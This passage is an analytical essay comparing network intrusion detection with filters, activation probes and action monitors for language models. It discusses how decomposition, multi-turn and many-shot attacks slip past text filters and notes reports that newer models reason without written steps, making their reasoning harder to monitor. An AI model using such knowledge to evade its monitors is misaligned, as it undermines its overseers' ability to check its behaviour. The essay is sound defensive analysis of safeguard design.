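This is less serious than it sounds, because the proof assumes the model can produce text of any length. With a length limit, the number of possible outputs is finite and a perfect filter exists in principle, though nobody may know how to build it. Infinitely many errors can also be extremely rare in practice. Amer and colleagues point out that a filter could approve a long list of outputs known to be harmless and block everything else. Such a filter would let no harm through, and it would rarely block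 ordinary users if the list covered nearly everything they need.

Attackers don't behave like ordinary users, however, so a low average error rate can hide a serious risk when the filter does let some harm through. Suppose attackers account for a share α of all uses, succeed with probability σ, and cause a loss of at least λ each time. Then:

expected loss per use ≥ ασλ

If one use in 10,000 is an attack, 5% of attacks succeed, and each success costs $1 million, the expected loss is at least $5 per use, no matter how well the filter performs on everyone else.

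Even perfect enforcement of a rule about text wouldn't reveal a user's intentions. A toxicologist and a poisoner can ask the same question and receive the same answer. Amer and colleagues treat a policy as a fixed set of forbidden outputs, so it makes no difference who the user is. Their analysis also leaves out decomposition attacks, which combine several permitted outputs.

Packet signatures were also only a proxy for harm. A request for phf did no damage to a server without the program. But the string was closely tied to one known weakness, and a security company could add a new signature when someone discovered another. Few harmful uses of a chatbot involve such distinctive text.

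The lack of a fixed order makes the problem worse. A missing packet leaves a gap in the numbering, which signals a network monitor to wait. After four harmless-looking questions, a chatbot monitor has no similar signal to show whether the task is complete, needs a fifth answer or never existed. Magnet's lists of components partly provide one, but only for attacks that experts have already described.

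Overlapping packets can be ambiguous too. But researchers could list every way two packets can overlap and test each one, whereas nobody can list every way two answers might be useful together.

### A filter with access to the model

Network engineers could avoid many problems of interpretation by running the detector on the computer it protected. Ptacek and Newsham noted that a host-based detector like this gets its information about what is happening from the operating system. They doubted that anyone could accurately reconstruct the same activity by watching login sessions over the network.

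An intruder who takes over a computer can disable a host-based detector or make it report false information. In *A Virtual Machine Introspection Based Architecture for Intrusion Detection*, Garfinkel and Rosenblum proposed a way to avoid this exposure while keeping a good view of the computer. They ran the protected system as a virtual machine, a simulated computer controlled by a separate layer of software, and put the detector outside it. Their prototype, Livewire, could inspect the virtual machine's memory, but an intruder inside couldn't easily tamper with the detector. The design could also pause the virtual machine if the detector crashed, so the detector didn't have to fail open.

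An activation probe is in a similar position, because it is separate from the model but reads the internal state the model uses to write its answer. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) points out that ordinary guard models can't use this information.

A probe also avoids differences in length and encoding, because it works from the text as the model processed it. Since the reply passes through the filter, the operator can withhold the reply if the check fails to run.

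A computer's memory and a model's activations are both hard to interpret. A detector can't make sense of the numbers in memory without information about how the operating system arranges them. Garfinkel and Rosenblum built this information into their detector, though an intruder who altered the operating system could still mislead some of its checks. Engineers can look up how memory is arranged because people designed it, but nobody designed the arrangement of a model's activations. A probe therefore has to learn from examples which patterns accompany harm, and it may miss kinds of harm that the examples don't include.

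Access to the activations may become more important as models improve. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey's main concern is misbehaviour by the models themselves, but the same trend would give a text-only monitor less evidence of how a model understood a user's request.

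These advantages belong to whoever runs the model. A business that builds a product on another company's model usually receives only text, so its own filter is in much the same position as a network IDS.

A model also has the advantage of being able to refuse. A server with the phf weakness carried out the request it received, while a model can judge a whole conversation and decline to answer. However, administrators could stop the phf attack by removing the program, whereas safety training only makes harmful answers less likely. The experiments with many-shot prompts showed that enough context can bring those answers back.

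### Where the pieces come together

An attack split across packets does nothing until the target computer reassembles it. The defender owns that computer and can put a monitor on it, so the whole attack is always available somewhere for inspection. The same is true of a multi-turn attack, whose pieces come together in the model's context.

In a decomposition attack, the pieces of a harmful request come together outside the service, so better reassembly by the filter doesn't help. The closest network equivalent is secret communication between two computers that an attacker controls. Handley and colleagues accepted that a monitor could do little to prevent this.

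A defender may be able to stop the last step if the attacker wants an AI agent to carry it out, because the action then has to happen in a system that someone can monitor. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can perfectly enforce a ban on a defined set of actions if it observes every action and can stop each one in time. The monitor doesn't have to predict what a program will do, because it intervenes only when the program attempts a banned action.

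The guarantee covers only harm that an operator can define as an action. A company could ban payments to unapproved accounts this way, but it couldn't ban false entries in an audit record so easily. Writing an entry is a normal action and the harm lies in the entry's content, so the monitor would again have to evaluate the meaning of the text.

### Why learned detectors struggled on networks

Many researchers tried to replace signatures with machine learning, usually by training a detector on normal traffic and having it flag anything unusual. Few network operators adopted the resulting detectors. Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson examined why in *Outside the Closed World* (2010), and several of their reasons also apply to language model monitors.

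They argued that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its training examples than at finding something new. Spam filters work well partly because they learn from huge collections of both wanted and unwanted email, whereas many network detectors had examples only of normal traffic. This objection applies less to most of the monitors tested on language models, which learn from both harmful and harmless examples, but it still applies to unfamiliar kinds of attack. The detector that Mishra and colleagues trained on four kinds of attack did only modestly better than chance on a fifth.

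Errors matter as much in chatbot filtering as in network detection. A false alarm from a network detector takes up an analyst's time, and a missed attack can do serious damage, whereas a shop that recommends the wrong book loses very little. Chatbot operators can, however, send a doubtful case to a more capable model before involving a person.

Sommer and Paxson also described a "semantic gap" between an alarm and what it means for the operator. A detector may correctly report that traffic is unusual without showing whether it is dangerous or even forbidden, which can depend on the site's own rules. Language models narrow this gap because they can apply a written policy and describe what they found, although their explanations may be wrong. A probe's score comes without an explanation. Local rules matter for prompts too, because a request to test a system for weaknesses may be routine from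 a security company and unacceptable from an anonymous account.

Network traffic also varied far more than researchers expected, even within one site, so a detector's baseline for normal behaviour didn't stay accurate. Conversations probably vary even more. In the study of distributed model extraction, thresholds set on early traffic became unreliable within weeks.

Testing was perhaps the hardest problem. Privacy concerns kept most sites from sharing real traffic, and researchers relied heavily on two public datasets that were about ten years old by 2010. Outside researchers who study chatbots also have few real attacks to work with and often generate their own, so a detector can score well by recognising the generator's style. AI companies, however, can test a monitor on real conversations, as Cunningham and colleagues did.

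Sommer and Paxson advised researchers to give a detector a narrow task and find out why it works. The best results for language models fit this advice, since Anthropic's classifiers cover only a narrow range of weapons questions. Monitors for cyberattacks, a broader subject, have produced more false alarms.

Packet filtering and prompt filtering differ most in how attackers behave. Sommer and Paxson thought most sites could leave deliberate evasion of a learned detector until they had solved the other problems, because evasion took considerable skill and most intruders looked for easier targets. A chatbot operator can't postpone dealing with evasion, because people who write jailbreaks try to get past the safeguards from the start, and each refusal gives them information for the next attempt.
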